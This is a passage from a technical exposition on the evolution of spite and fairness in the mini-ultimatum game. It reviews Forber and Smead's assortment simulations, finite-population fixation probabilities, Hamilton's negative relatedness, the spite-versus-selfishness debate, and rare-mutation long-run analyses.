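The runs in the table still include lenient–fair populations, which random pairing with mutation had already shown to be fragile. Forber and Smead therefore repeated the simulations with a mutation rate of m = 0.001. In each step, a strategy with share x, payoff F and population average F̄ moves to the new share

(1 − m) x F / F̄ + m/4

The continuous counterpart is

dx/dt = x((1 − m)F − F̄) + (m/4) F̄

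Forber and Smead print the continuous equation with m/4 alone as its last term. With this term, the shares stop adding up to 1 when the average payoff differs from 1, as it does in the spiteful–lenient mixture. The simulations used the discrete version, which does not have this problem.

| r− | Runs ending near all selfish (%) | Runs ending near the spiteful–lenient mixture (%) | Fair offers (%) |
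|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 88.59 | 11.41 | 6.00 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 100 | 46.62 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 100 | 40.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 100 | 34.37 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 100 | 26.78 |

Runs no longer end in a lenient–fair population, because mutation raises the lenient share until unfair offers can spread, as it does with random pairing. Above the threshold, the population then moves to the spiteful–lenient mixture instead of the selfish state. Forber and Smead conclude that only spite can maintain a substantial proportion of fair offers.

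That conclusion depends on which mutations are likely. Forber and Smead note that a mostly fair population can be stable if lenient players mutate into fair ones sufficiently more often than other mutations occur. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that uniform mutation raises offers by itself, but their objection is weaker here. The same mutation rate yields almost no fair offers at r− = 0, so mutation alone cannot explain the 47 per cent at r− = 0.15.

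### Positive assortment

Almost nothing changes if players meet their own type more often than by chance. Forber and Smead let each player meet its own type with probability r+ and a random partner otherwise. As r+ rose from 0 to 0.30, the share of runs that ended with only selfish players increased from 71.46 to 72.49 per cent. With mutation, every run ended near the selfish state.

This is because two selfish players earn 1 each, as much as two fair or two lenient players, since each player's gains in one role cancel their losses in the other. Only spiteful players do badly with their own kind. Forber and Smead contrast this with the Nash demand game, in which both players name a share at the same time and get nothing if the shares add up to more than the total. Greedy players who meet in that game get nothing, so positive assortment favours an even split.

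### Why fair offers spread alongside spite

Spiteful responders in effect punish unfair offers, even though they make such offers themselves. In the mixture at r− = 0.2, responders refuse 48 per cent of spiteful players' offers, so spiteful players earn 0.468 as proposers, compared with 0.5 for lenient players. They make up the difference as responders, because they meet lenient proposers more often than lenient players do.

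Two strategies make fair offers, and the lenient one survives because it also accepts the 0.1 that a spiteful proposer offers. Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds* quotes Forber's suggestion that fairness arose as "a solution of handling these anti-social types". That describes the model well if fairness means only making fair offers, since the players who also reject unfair ones disappear from the mixture.

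Refusals here raise the relative payoff of offering half, as punishment does. But Forber and Smead point out that nobody in the mixture expects a fair offer, and the pairing rule gives another reason not to call the refusals punishment. A selfish newcomer and a spiteful resident make identical offers, but at r− = 0.2 responders refuse 60 per cent of the newcomer's offers and only 48 per cent of the resident's, because residents avoid their own type. This avoidance keeps the newcomer out. In a lenient–fair population, by contrast, the prospect of refusal keeps offers fair.

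Some press coverage blurred this distinction. *Study suggest people act fairly due to spite, not altruism* (2014) reported that players refused reasonable offers when they had felt slighted earlier, and that people are fair because they fear spite. But players in the model have no memory of earlier meetings and no foresight. Forber and Smead suggest that punishment could later have evolved from spite that arose in single encounters, once individuals kept track of reputations, but their model does not include that step.

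### How much depends on the pairing rule

The formula for F is undefined when only one strategy is left, because there is no different partner to meet. Forber and Smead assume that those meetings then give a payoff of zero, so at r− = 0.2 players in an all-selfish population get 0.8. Their payoff jumps to 0.82 if a tiny number of spiteful players arrive, 0.90 if the newcomers are fair, and 1.08 if they are lenient. This happens because a fifth of each resident's meetings are with newcomers, however rare they are. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, examine the same rule and object that with three or more strategies no choice of payoff for the single-strategy state can remove the jump.

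Forber and Smead add mutation partly to get around this, since it keeps every type present. Their proof of invasion covers only the case where all the newcomers are spiteful, and other newcomers can delay the invasion. If spiteful, lenient and fair players arrive in equal numbers at r− = 0.2, the selfish residents earn 0.933 and the spiteful newcomers 0.90, so the spiteful players decline at first. Lenient and fair newcomers earn only 0.6 and 0.5 and decline faster, so spiteful players soon make up most of the newcomers. The residents' payoff then falls below 0.90, and spite begins to grow.

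A more serious problem is that the numbers of meetings don't match. Suppose one player in a thousand is spiteful and r− is 0.2. Each of the 999 selfish players has a spiteful partner in about a fifth of their meetings. If everyone has the same number of meetings, the selfish players have about 200 times as many mixed meetings as the spiteful player does. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) require the two counts to be equal, and show that rare mutants in an infinite population then cannot face negative assortment. Almost every resident has to meet another resident because mutants are so rare. This doesn't hold in a finite population, where a single mutant is already a noticeable fraction of everyone's possible partners.

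If the number of spiteful players paired with selfish ones must equal the number of selfish players paired with spiteful ones, a selfish population can resist spite at any r−. Even under the strongest possible assortment, which pairs every spiteful player with a selfish one, spite would gain only once its share exceeded 1 − d, or 10 per cent at d = 0.9. With weaker assortment it needs a larger initial share. At the same d, if a fifth of the population is paired to make as many mixed pairs as possible and the rest at random, spite gains on selfishness only while its share is between 36 and 64 per cent. It never gains unless the fraction paired to make mixed pairs exceeds (1 − d)/d, or 1/9. Exceeding this minimum no longer guarantees that a few spiteful players can invade.

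The mixture depends much less on the mismatch, because both of its types are common. At r− = 0.15, meetings between spiteful and lenient players make up 29.2 per cent of all meetings when counted from the spiteful side and 28.0 per cent when counted from the lenient side, so a small correction would remove the gap. Forber and Smead's case that spite can persist is therefore stronger than their case that it can start from almost nothing in a selfish population. The disappearance of the selfish ending from r− = 0.15 on is part of the weaker case.

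Izquierdo and colleagues propose a different rule, in which a player looks at k random candidates and picks one with a different strategy if there is one. A player's payoff counts only the meetings that the player initiates, so the numbers on the two sides need not match. Payoffs no longer jump, because a selfish player can find a spiteful partner only if one turns up among the candidates. A strategy stays stable for any k if it earns strictly more against itself than every other strategy earns against it. The selfish strategy is therefore stable at d = 0.9, where it earns 1 against itself and the others earn at most 0.9 against it.

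Spite still does well under the rule once its share is large enough. In a population of only selfish and spiteful players with k = 2, spite grows once its share passes about 6 per cent, and it settles at about 94 per cent. With ten candidates, the threshold is a little over 1 per cent. Chance or migration could push spite past the threshold, but the replicator equation alone cannot.

Forber and Smead also give every strategy the same fixed r−. They acknowledge that this fits assortment with an outside cause, such as a small population in which nobody can meet themselves, better than assortment by partner choice, whose degree may depend on the strategy and how common it is. Judging by the payoffs, partner choice would often work against negative assortment. Only spiteful players earn least with their own type. Selfish players earn 1 with each other and 0.1 with a spiteful partner, and lenient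 players earn 1 with each other and 0.6 with anyone who makes unfair offers. If players could recognise strategies and choose partners by what they would earn, selfish and lenient players would avoid spiteful ones, and lenient players would seek out partners who make fair offers.

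## Replace the infinite population with a finite one

In an infinite population, negative assortment needs a cause outside the game. A finite population produces some by itself, because nobody can play against themselves. If two spiteful and three selfish players all play one another, each selfish player has two spiteful partners out of four, and each spiteful player has only one. With k spiteful players among N, the chance of a spiteful partner is k/(N − 1) for a selfish player and (k − 1)/(N − 1) for a spiteful one. The difference is 1/(N − 1) for any k. Unlike under Forber and Smead's pairing rule, the number of meetings between selfish and spiteful players is the same whichever type you count from, because both members of a pair count the same meeting.

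Hamilton described the effect in terms of kinship. According to Foster and colleagues, he first thought selection could not favour spite, but changed his mind after discussions with the population geneticist George Price. Under his rule for altruism, selection can also favour harm if the actor and recipient are negatively related.

Relatedness in this sense is measured against the population average, which is set at 0. If that average includes the actor, whose relatedness to themselves is 1, then their relatedness to each of the other N − 1 members is −1/(N − 1). That is −0.25 in a population of five and about −0.01 in a population of 100. When a responder refuses, they lose 1 − d and the proposer loses d, so by Hamilton's rule refusal should spread if d/(N − 1) is larger than 1 − d.

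### The population size at which spite stops paying

The payoff table gives the same condition. Let k of the N players be spiteful and the rest selfish, and let everyone average their results over N − 1 opponents:

selfish: [(N − k − 1) + k(1 − d)] / (N − 1)

spiteful: (N − k)d / (N − 1)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

spiteful − selfish = [1 − N(1 − d)] / (N − 1)

The lead does not depend on the number of spiteful players, so a single spiteful mutant has the same lead or deficit as a large group. Spite is ahead only if N is below 1/(1 − d), which is 4 players at d = 0.75, 10 at d = 0.9 and 100 at d = 0.99. The formula for the lead is the same as under negative assortment, rd − (1 − d), but with 1/(N − 1) in place of r−.

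A spiteful player gets ahead by losing less than the others do. One spiteful player among four selfish ones earns 0.9 and reduces each selfish player's payoff from 1 to 0.775. If players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, the spiteful player's share of births rises from 20 to 22.5 per cent. This advantage disappears in a population of ten, where a lone spiteful player earns 0.9 out of a total of 9, the same 10 per cent share that a selfish player would have. In a population of twenty, its share is 4.7 per cent, less than the 5 per cent that a selfish player would have.

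When lenient and fair players are present too, the result depends on the number of unfair proposers instead of N. If there are U of them, selfish and spiteful together, the lead becomes

spiteful − selfish = [1 − U(1 − d)] / (N − 1)

Among 98 lenient players, one selfish player and one spiteful player, the selfish player earns 1.387 and the spiteful one 1.395. With random pairing in an infinite population, spiteful players always earn less than selfish ones. In a finite population, spiteful players earn more as long as fewer than ten players make unfair offers, although in a large population the advantage is too small to matter much compared with chance.

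Taylor and colleagues prove more generally that if strategy A earns more against B than B earns against A, selection favours A in a small enough population, whatever the two earn against their own kind. The shift from favouring one strategy to favouring the other can be gradual as the population grows. In one of their examples, A earns 3.1 against itself and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against itself. A earns more than B against either opponent, yet selection favours B in populations of up to 21. It favours A in every respect only from 102 upwards, and at sizes in between, a lone mutant of either type does worse than the residents. The selfish and spiteful strategies have no such intermediate range, because the lead is the same for every k.

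### The chance of taking over

With pairwise imitation, the ratio g(j) from the fixation formula is e^(−w × lead). The lead L is the same at every step, so the sum in the formula is a geometric series:

ρ = (1 − e^(−wL)) / (1 − e^(−wNL))

Traulsen and colleagues give a closed formula of this kind for all games with a constant payoff gap. At d = 0.9 and selection strength 1, a single spiteful mutant in a selfish population has these chances:

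| Population size N | Spiteful player's lead | Chance of taking over | Neutral chance 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | −0.053 | 0.029 | 0.05 |
| 100 | −0.091 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

Raising the population size from N = 20 to N = 100 less than doubles a spiteful mutant's deficit, but its chance of taking over falls from more than half the neutral value to about a thousandth of it. The mutant's descendants must grow in number from one to 100 against a steady disadvantage, and each step multiplies the odds against them. Even if spiteful players start as half of a population of 100, they take over only about 1 per cent of the time.

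Stronger selection widens the difference between small and large populations. At selection strength 10, the chance rises to 0.71 at N = 5 and falls to about 0.00002 at N = 20. At selection strength 0.1, the chance at N = 20 is 0.048, close to neutral. The table uses average payoffs, as Patra and colleagues do. Traulsen and colleagues instead sum each player's payoffs over all opponents, which multiplies the lead by N − 1. Summing leaves the threshold at ten players but lowers the chance at N = 20 from 0.029 to less than four in a billion.

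Traulsen and Hauert show that the probability of a spiteful mutant taking over a selfish population, divided by the probability of a selfish mutant taking over a spiteful one, is a product of the same terms g(j). Here that ratio is e^(w(1 − N(1 − d))). At selection strength w = 1, spite is 1.65 times as likely to replace selfishness as the other way round at N = 5, and 0.37 times as likely at N = 20. The exponent cannot exceed w, however small the population or extreme the demand, so a small population gives spite only a modest advantage. But the exponent can fall without limit as N grows, which puts spite at an overwhelming disadvantage in a large population.

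### Spiteful players against fair and lenient ones

Spite has no protection against fair players. With k spiteful players and N − k fair ones, the same kind of subtraction gives

fair − spiteful = (N − 2) / (2(N − 1))

This is positive for every N above 2 and does not depend on d. A fair and a spiteful player earn 0.5 each when they meet, but two fair players earn 1 each and two spiteful players earn nothing. Fair players therefore earn more on average whenever players of the same type meet, which happens in every population larger than two. At N = 5, a single fair player replaces four spiteful ones with probability 0.37. At N = 100 the probability is 0.39, compared with 0.01 by chance alone.

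The next table covers every contest between two types in a population of five, at d = 0.9 and selection strength 1. Each entry is the chance that a single newcomer of the column type takes over a population of the row type. The neutral value is 0.20.

| Residents | Selfish newcomer | Spiteful newcomer | Lenient newcomer | Fair newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | – | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Spiteful | 0.15 | – | 0.19 | 0.37 |
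| Lenient | 0.43 | 0.32 | – | 0.20 |
| Fair | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 | – |

In a population this small, the strategies can replace one another in a cycle. Spiteful players tend to replace selfish ones, and fair players tend to replace spiteful ones. Lenient players can then replace fair ones by chance, after which selfish players spread easily. With more than ten players, selection opposes spite in a selfish population, so spiteful players no longer tend to replace selfish ones.

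The selfish and fair strategies are evenly matched, and the chance of a transition is 0.15 in either direction. Zhang and Fu likewise found that selfishness and fairness compete equally when only these two are present, and that adding lenient and spiteful players changes the balance. The time a population spends in each state depends on these chances and on mutation.

### Populations that grow and shrink

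Hamilton doubted that spite in small populations mattered in nature. He argued in 1971 that a population small enough for spite to evolve is already in danger, and that spite would be like "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". Smead and Forber tested this argument in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (2019). They had already found, in a 2013 model, that unconditional spite, which harms everyone alike, can evolve in a finite population whose size changes. But that model was deterministic, so it left out the runs of bad luck that can wipe out a small population.

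Smead and Forber's game has two types, social and spiteful. Two social players earn b + c each, and two spiteful players earn nothing. When the types meet, the spiteful player earns b and the social player earns c. Setting b = d and c = 1 − d gives the payoffs of the selfish and spiteful strategies in the ultimatum game. The selfish strategy corresponds to the social type, since accepting a bad offer harms nobody. With these values, their threshold for spite, N < b/c + 1, becomes N < 1/(1 − d).

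In the simulations, an individual reproduces in each generation with a probability equal to its average payoff plus 0.1, and dies with probability N/K, where N is the population size and K is the carrying capacity. Births and deaths therefore balance when N is K times the average reproduction probability. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.01, a social population settles at about 0.81K and a spiteful one at about 0.1K. If K is 200, these sizes are 162 and 20, and spite is advantageous only below 71. Each type therefore has the advantage at the population size it produces.

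Smead and Forber started each run with between one and ten individuals of each type and looked at the outcome after 10,000 generations. With a carrying capacity (K) of 50 or 100, extinction was a serious threat, as Hamilton predicted. A spiteful population with K = 100 hovers around ten individuals, so a few unlucky generations can drive it extinct. With K = 200 and a small cost, spite regularly took over and persisted, more often than at any other capacity they tried. With K = 400, social players prevailed.

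So Hamilton's objection holds only in part of the range, though spite also persists only in a narrow part. Where spite persists also depends on the baseline reproduction rate, which Smead and Forber fixed at 0.1. That rate alone determines how large a purely spiteful population can be, so with a lower baseline, the same carrying capacity would support fewer spiteful individuals and extinction would be more likely.

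### When larger benefits favour spite

If the success of spite depends on how much harm it does relative to its cost, spite should do better when a spiteful player can withhold something more valuable. Forber and Smead (2014) found in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior* that cooperation becomes less likely to evolve as its benefits grow, even if cooperating is the better choice against every opponent.

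Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, sets out the model in detail. A prosocial player gives their partner a benefit b, and a spiteful player pays a cost a to withhold it, which leaves the partner with 1. Two prosocial players therefore earn b each, and two spiteful players earn 1 − a. In a mixed pair, the prosocial player earns 1 and the spiteful player b − a. Averaging over N − 1 opponents, the spiteful player's lead is (b − 1)/(N − 1) − a, so selection favours spite when

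b > a(N − 1) + 1

With a = 0.1, b has to exceed 3.4 in a population of 25 and 10.9 in a population of 100. Forber and Smead call this the spite effect. It arises entirely because no individual is paired with itself.

In the ultimatum game a larger sum does not have this effect. Doubling the sum doubles both what the proposer loses and what the responder gives up, so the threshold stays at ten players. The paradox needs a cost that stays fixed while the benefit grows. Raising the unfair demand d does shift the balance, because a refusal then takes more from the proposer and the responder gives up less.

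Forber and Smead also identified a nearly neutral effect, which does not require spite to have any advantage. If players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, the ratio between payoffs is what matters. In an almost entirely prosocial population with a = 0.1, a spiteful player earns 5 per cent less than the others when b is 2, but only 0.5 per cent less when b is 20. With such a small difference, chance largely decides which type wins. To isolate this effect, they changed the payoff formulas to remove players' lower chance of meeting their own type. Selection then never favoured spite, but spite still won more often as b rose, up to a limit of one half.

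The nearly neutral effect depends on the reproduction rule. Under pairwise imitation, players compare payoffs by subtraction, so the spiteful player's deficit is 0.1 whether b is 2 or 20, and raising b would not change drift. The spite effect occurs under either rule, because the rule does not change which player is ahead.

Heydon tried two additions to the game that might weaken the paradox. In the first, two spiteful players who meet lose extra payoff, for example because they fight. In the second, two prosocial players who meet receive an extra benefit, for example because they can hunt larger prey together. Heydon calls both additions partial solutions, and they protect prosocial behaviour in different ways.

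With N = 100, a = 0.1 and b = 26, spite wins in the original game. An extra cost of 1 for spiteful pairs does not stop the first spiteful mutant, who has no other spiteful player to meet. Spite spreads until there are about 16 spiteful players and then loses its advantage. If prosocial pairs instead get an extra benefit of 1, a lone spiteful player does worse than the prosocial majority, so spite cannot start to spread. But if spite is already common, prosocial players gain on it only once there are at least 17 of them, so a single prosocial mutant does badly. When spiteful players meet lenient ones, the ultimatum game resembles the first case, because spiteful players refuse each other's offers and this limits their share of the population.

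With the spite effect removed, selection never favours spite under either addition. But Heydon finds that when b is very large, spite may still take over by drift in roughly half of all populations.

### A taste for refusing unfair offers

So far every player has had a fixed offer. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, let evolution act on preferences instead. Players inherit their preferences and choose rationally given them. Some care only about money. Others also get satisfaction from refusing an unfair offer, enough to outweigh the small share they give up. Only money, not satisfaction, affects how many offspring a player has. Players know how many of each type there are but cannot tell which type another player is.

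The taste for refusal affects only what a player does as responder. As proposers, both types make whichever offer earns more on average. With an unfair demand of 0.9 and a group of five, the group changes as follows:

| Vengeful players | Offers by money-minded players | Offers by vengeful players | Payoff, money-minded | Payoff, vengeful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unfair | unfair | 0.775 | 0.90 |
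| 2 | fair | unfair | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 3 or more | fair | fair | 1 | 1 |

A lone vengeful player behaves like a spiteful player among selfish ones and has the same lead of 0.125. When there are two, money-minded players expect too many refusals and switch to fair offers, so they behave like lenient players. The two vengeful players still make unfair offers, because each faces one fewer refuser than a money-minded player does. With a third vengeful player, everyone offers half, so vengeful players have nothing to refuse and their willingness to refuse doesn't lower their payoff.

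Huck and Oechssler show that vengeful players gain whenever unfair offers occur, if the population is smaller than the same threshold, 1/(1 − d). Fair offers then prevail in the long run from any starting point. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on where the population starts.

This result depends on players being able to change their offers. With fixed strategies, Huck and Oechssler reach the opposite conclusion, that unfair offers occur almost always. A fair population can drift towards leniency, and a selfish mutant can then spread. To return to fairness, a selfish population needs a spiteful mutant followed by a fair or lenient one, and Huck and Oechssler take the need for two mutations as a sign that the selfish state is stable. Their vengeful players need only one mutation, because players who began by making unfair offers switch to fair ones as soon as fair offers earn more.

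However, counting mutations may overstate the stability of the selfish state. In a group of five, both steps out of it have a better than neutral chance of taking over, 0.25 for the spiteful mutant and 0.37 for the fair one. The route from fair to selfish also takes two steps, with chances of 0.20 and 0.43. The chances multiply to about 0.09 for either route, so they give the selfish state no advantage.

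To make the result apply to large populations, Huck and Oechssler divide the population into groups that play only among themselves. A group splits when it reaches a maximum size, and each part keeps at least one player of each type where possible. They conclude that if the maximum is below 1/(1 − d), fair offers almost always prevail as mutation becomes rare, whatever the size of the whole population.

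This extension is less secure than the result for a single small population. Huck and Oechssler assume that players in all groups compete for the same resources, so a player's growth depends on how their payoff compares with everyone else's. But the proof that one vengeful mutant can convert a money-minded group compares payoffs only inside that group. In a group of five, the mutant earns 0.90 and the others 0.775, but players in groups without a mutant earn 1, so the mutant does worse than almost everyone outside its group. The threshold applies only if players compete with as few people as they play with.

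Huck and Oechssler also concede that assuming players know the composition of their group is demanding, and conjecture that a one-period delay in learning about changes would not undermine the result. They think the result explains why people enter laboratories with a dislike of unfair offers. Once a preference has evolved in small groups, people act on it even where it brings them no advantage.

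### Spite or selfishness

Biologists disagree about whether harm that benefits the actor in a small population counts as spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that it is selfishness. They measure fitness by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. In a population of constant size, when one individual has fewer surviving offspring, others have more. A harmful act therefore affects the actor, the victims and the bystanders who benefit because the victims compete less.

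Patel and colleagues measure how closely victims are related to the actor relative to bystanders. If the actor harms others at random, victims and bystanders are equally similar to the actor, and relatedness is zero. Harm then has no indirect benefit through kin, so it can spread only if the actor ends up with more surviving offspring, which makes the harm selfish.

Hamilton's relatedness of −1/(N − 1) results from counting the actor among the bystanders. When harm reduces competition, the whole population shares the relief, and the actor gets 1/N of it. In Hamilton's accounting, this share looks like a benefit from harming negatively related individuals, but Patel and colleagues count it as a direct gain. It is largest in small populations because the actor makes up more of them.

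In an ultimatum game played in a population of five, a player who refuses unfair offers earns less but has 22.5 per cent of the births instead of 20. By this standard, the strategy called spiteful is selfish whenever selection favours it in a small well-mixed population. The gulls that kill their neighbours' chicks benefit in the same way, by facing fewer competitors.

Patel and colleagues applied the argument to a well-known model of territory size by Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker, in which animals claim more land than they need and so shut others out. The predicted territory is 1/(aN), where a is the fertility lost for each extra unit of land. If a is 0.05, an animal should claim 2 units in a population of 10 and 1 unit in a population of 20. Both ways of counting give this prediction, but one describes the animal as giving up fertility to harm others, and the other describes it as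 clearing space for its own offspring.

Krupp (2013) proposed classifying acts by their primary effects alone, rather than by the actor's eventual gain, and Patel and colleagues respond to this proposal. On Krupp's view, a refusal is spiteful in a population of any size, because the responder gives up 1 − d to take d away from the proposer. Forber (2013), in *Fitness measures and the evolution of social behavior*, makes the more general point that the labels depend on how a researcher measures fitness. A refusal looks spiteful if the researcher measures payoffs from the game, but selfish if the researcher measures shares of the next generation.

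Patel and colleagues defend their classification because it separates behaviours that evolve under different conditions. Selfish harm evolves only when there are few competitors, but it doesn't require the ability to tell others apart. Spite in their strict sense evolves only when the harm falls on individuals less similar to the actor than bystanders are, which they say requires recognising kin. The distinction matters to field biologists studying animals such as male fig wasps, which fight for females inside a fig. The males fight more fiercely when fewer of them share the fig. Researchers have cited them as a possible case of spite, but unless the males treat relatives differently, their behaviour fits selfish harm.

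By the same standard, the two routes to spite in the ultimatum game deserve different labels, although they share a formula. In a small population, the refuser gains directly from reduced competition. In Forber and Smead's infinite population with negative assortment, one refusal reduces competition too little to benefit the refuser noticeably, and the pairing rule makes the victims less similar to the refuser than the average player is, so refusing would be spite on either definition. If small groups keep playing among themselves but compete with thousands of others for places in the next generation, the small-population advantage disappears, but negative assortment, where it exists, would still favor spite.

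Recognition may not be the only way to get strict spite. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* calls an act strong spite if it lowers the fitness of both actor and recipients, and weak spite if the actor benefits directly. In its model, individuals accept an immediate loss to damage the environment for whoever lives there later. Strong spite evolved even in local populations of 50. Individuals disperse only over limited distances, so the place and time of the damage may determine who is harmed, as recognition does in other models. None of the ultimatum models discussed so far includes such a delay, and a refused offer harms only the proposer who made it.

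## Add mutation and measure the long run

A fixation probability describes only one mutant's attempt to take over a population. A spiteful mutant takes over a selfish population of five a quarter of the time, but the spiteful players then face new mutants, one of which may replace them. To find out how common spite is in the long run, we have to follow the whole chain of takeovers. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) gives a simple way to do this when mutations are rare.

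### Hopping between single-type populations

Suppose that mutations are so rare that each mutant type either takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears. The population then consists of a single type almost all the time. It hops from all-i to all-j when a mutant of type j appears and its descendants take over, so the hop rate is the mutation rate times the fixation probability ρ(i→j).

Let x(i) be the fraction of time that everyone is of type i. In the long run the population must leave each state as often as it enters it:

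x(i) × Σ ρ(i→j) = Σ x(j) ρ(j→i)

Both sums run over all types j other than i, and the fractions x add up to 1. If every mutation is equally likely, the mutation rate multiplies both sides and cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the exact rate as long as mutations are rare enough.

Fudenberg and Imhof prove that this shortcut becomes exact as the mutation rate approaches zero. The time the population spends with two types present shrinks in proportion to the mutation rate, and the time with three or more shrinks faster. A population of 100 with four strategies has 176,851 possible compositions, but the method tracks only the four in which everyone plays the same strategy. Researchers still use it for ultimatum games. Patra and colleagues apply it to eight strategies, including prejudiced ones, and *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) applies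 it to 16 pairs of strategies in a repeated game.

With only selfish and spiteful players, the balance condition gives a spiteful share of ρ(selfish→spiteful) divided by the sum of the two fixation probabilities. At N = 5, d = 0.9 and selection strength 1, that is 0.253 / (0.253 + 0.153), or 62 per cent.

### The four strategies in the long run

When all four strategies are available, spite does much worse. The next table gives the percentage of time the population spends in each state, for pairwise imitation with d = 0.9, selection strength 1 and equally likely mutations. If payoffs made no difference, every entry would be 25.

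| Population size N | Selfish | Spiteful | Lenient | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.9 | 30.0 | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 30.8 | 20.9 | 13.5 | 34.8 |
| 10 | 40.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 40.6 |
| 20 | 59.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 32.8 |
| 100 | 99.95 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

At N = 5 spite has the advantage over selfishness, but its share is below both the selfish share and the 25 per cent expected by chance alone. Fair players are the main reason. A spiteful population lasts for about four mutants on average before one of them takes over, while selfish and fair populations last for about seven. Fair players make slightly more than half of the takeovers that end a spiteful population. Without the fair strategy, spite would be the most common of the remaining three, with 44 per cent against 42 for selfishness and 15 for leniency.

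For weak selection, a short calculation shows when spite does better than chance. Add up a strategy's lead over its rival at every stage of a contest, from one mutant to N − 1. Spite's total is 1 − N(1 − d) against selfish players, exactly the same against lenient players, and −(N − 2)/2 against fair ones. The three add up to a positive number only if

N < 6 / (5 − 4d)

At d = 0.9 the limit is about 4.3, and it stays below 6 however extreme the demand. The same limit holds almost exactly at selection strength 1, where spite's share is 25.1 per cent at N = 4. The threshold of ten players at d = 0.9 therefore applies only to the contest with selfish players. With five to nine players, spite beats selfishness one to one but is still rarer than expected by chance.

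Stronger selection makes the cycle of takeovers more regular. At N = 5 and selection strength 10, selection drives every step except the one from fair to lenient, and the population is fair 71 per cent of the time, spiteful 13 per cent, selfish 10 per cent and lenient 7 per cent. Spite is now more common than selfishness, but it is mostly a stage on the way to fairness.

Spite has the same role in a population of 100, although it is almost never seen there. Mutants rarely take over a selfish population of that size. When one does, it is spiteful in 98 per cent of cases, because a fair mutant loses far more than a spiteful one while both are rare. The long-run result at N = 100 also matches the result for the infinite population under random pairing, where mutation left every run close to all selfish.

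### Which mutations are likely

The mutation rate cancels only if all types mutate equally often. In an example by Fudenberg and Imhof with three strategies and ten players, the second strategy has a share of 6 per cent. When they make its users a hundred times less likely to mutate, its share rises to 87 per cent. In a population of 50, the same change raises the share only from almost nothing to 0.4 per cent, because selection against the strategy is much stronger.

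The spiteful share is equally sensitive to this kind of change. If spiteful players in a population of five mutated a tenth as often as everyone else, each spiteful population would last ten times as long, and spite's share would rise from 21 to 73 per cent. Nothing in the ultimatum game suggests such a difference, but a model in which mutation represents experimentation might have one. Spiteful players earn nothing from each other, so they would have good reason to experiment more, which would lower their share instead.

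The long-run shares also depend on which types a mutant can become. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that restricting the possible mutations lowered cooperation in two well-known models. A natural restriction in the mini-ultimatum game is to let a mutation change either the offer or the response, but not both. Selfish players can then become spiteful or lenient but not fair, and spiteful players can become selfish or fair but not lenient. At N = 5 the long-run shares are then 29.5 per cent selfish, 20.0 spiteful, 14.3 lenient and 36.2 fair. No share moves by more than 1.5 percentage points, so the result for spite holds under this restriction.

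### Mixtures that break the method

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, examined how rare mutations must be by comparing the method with the exact long-run distribution for games with two strategies. They measure the error as the share of probability that the method puts in the wrong place. In most games, the mutation rate only has to be small compared with 1/(N ln N). For two strategies with equal payoffs, such as lenient and fair when there are no unfair offers, their bound keeps the error under 5 per cent if there is at most one mutation in about 1,700 steps at N = 5, or one in about 83,000 at N = 100.

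The exception is a game in which each strategy does better than the other when rare. Selection then preserves a mixture, and it may be a very long time before either strategy takes over. Wu and colleagues show that in such games the mutation rate has to shrink exponentially with N, roughly as e^(−N)/√N. The spiteful and lenient strategies form such a game, since they settle into a mixture in the infinite population.

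Payoffs determine how fast the required rate falls. At d = 0.9 and selection strength 1, the exponent is closer to 0.08N than to N, but this is still a problem at N = 100. A single spiteful mutant in a lenient population has only a 0.005 per cent chance of taking over completely, so the method treats nearly every such invasion as a failure. But almost a third of these mutants establish a mixture of around 41 spiteful and 59 lenient players, which would last for between two and three million steps if no other type appeared. With one mutation per thousand steps, more than two thousand new mutants would arrive in that time, and the method cannot represent their arrival because it has no mixed states.

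The error has little effect on the figures in the table. At N = 5 a contest between spiteful and lenient players lasts only about 30 steps, too few for the mixture to affect the results much. At N = 100 the population is rarely lenient to begin with, and a selfish mutant who enters the mixture earns more than both residents. But the method would be unreliable for any large population in which something keeps selfish players out, as negative assortment did in Forber and Smead's model. There the population ends up in the spiteful–lenient mixture, which the method omits because it lists only single-type states.

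### Any offer and any demand

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) studies the long run without limiting players to two offers. Each player has an offer p and a lowest acceptable offer q, both between 0 and 1. In a Moran process with 100 players, everyone plays everyone else, and a player's weight for reproduction rises exponentially with its average payoff times the selection strength w. At each step, a newcomer inherits its parent's p and q, except that with probability u both are drawn at random from the whole range. Each simulation ran for 100 million steps.

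When selection is very weak, the average offer and the average demand are both close to 0.5, the middle of the range. As selection becomes stronger, both fall towards zero, and demands fall faster than offers. Over a wide range of intermediate selection strengths, the average offer is higher than the average demand, which is clearly above zero. Rand and colleagues count a simulation as matching human experiments if the average offer is between 0.3 and 0.5 and the average demand is between 0.2 and 0.35. Matches occur at every mutation rate they show, but selection has to be stronger when the mutation rate is higher.

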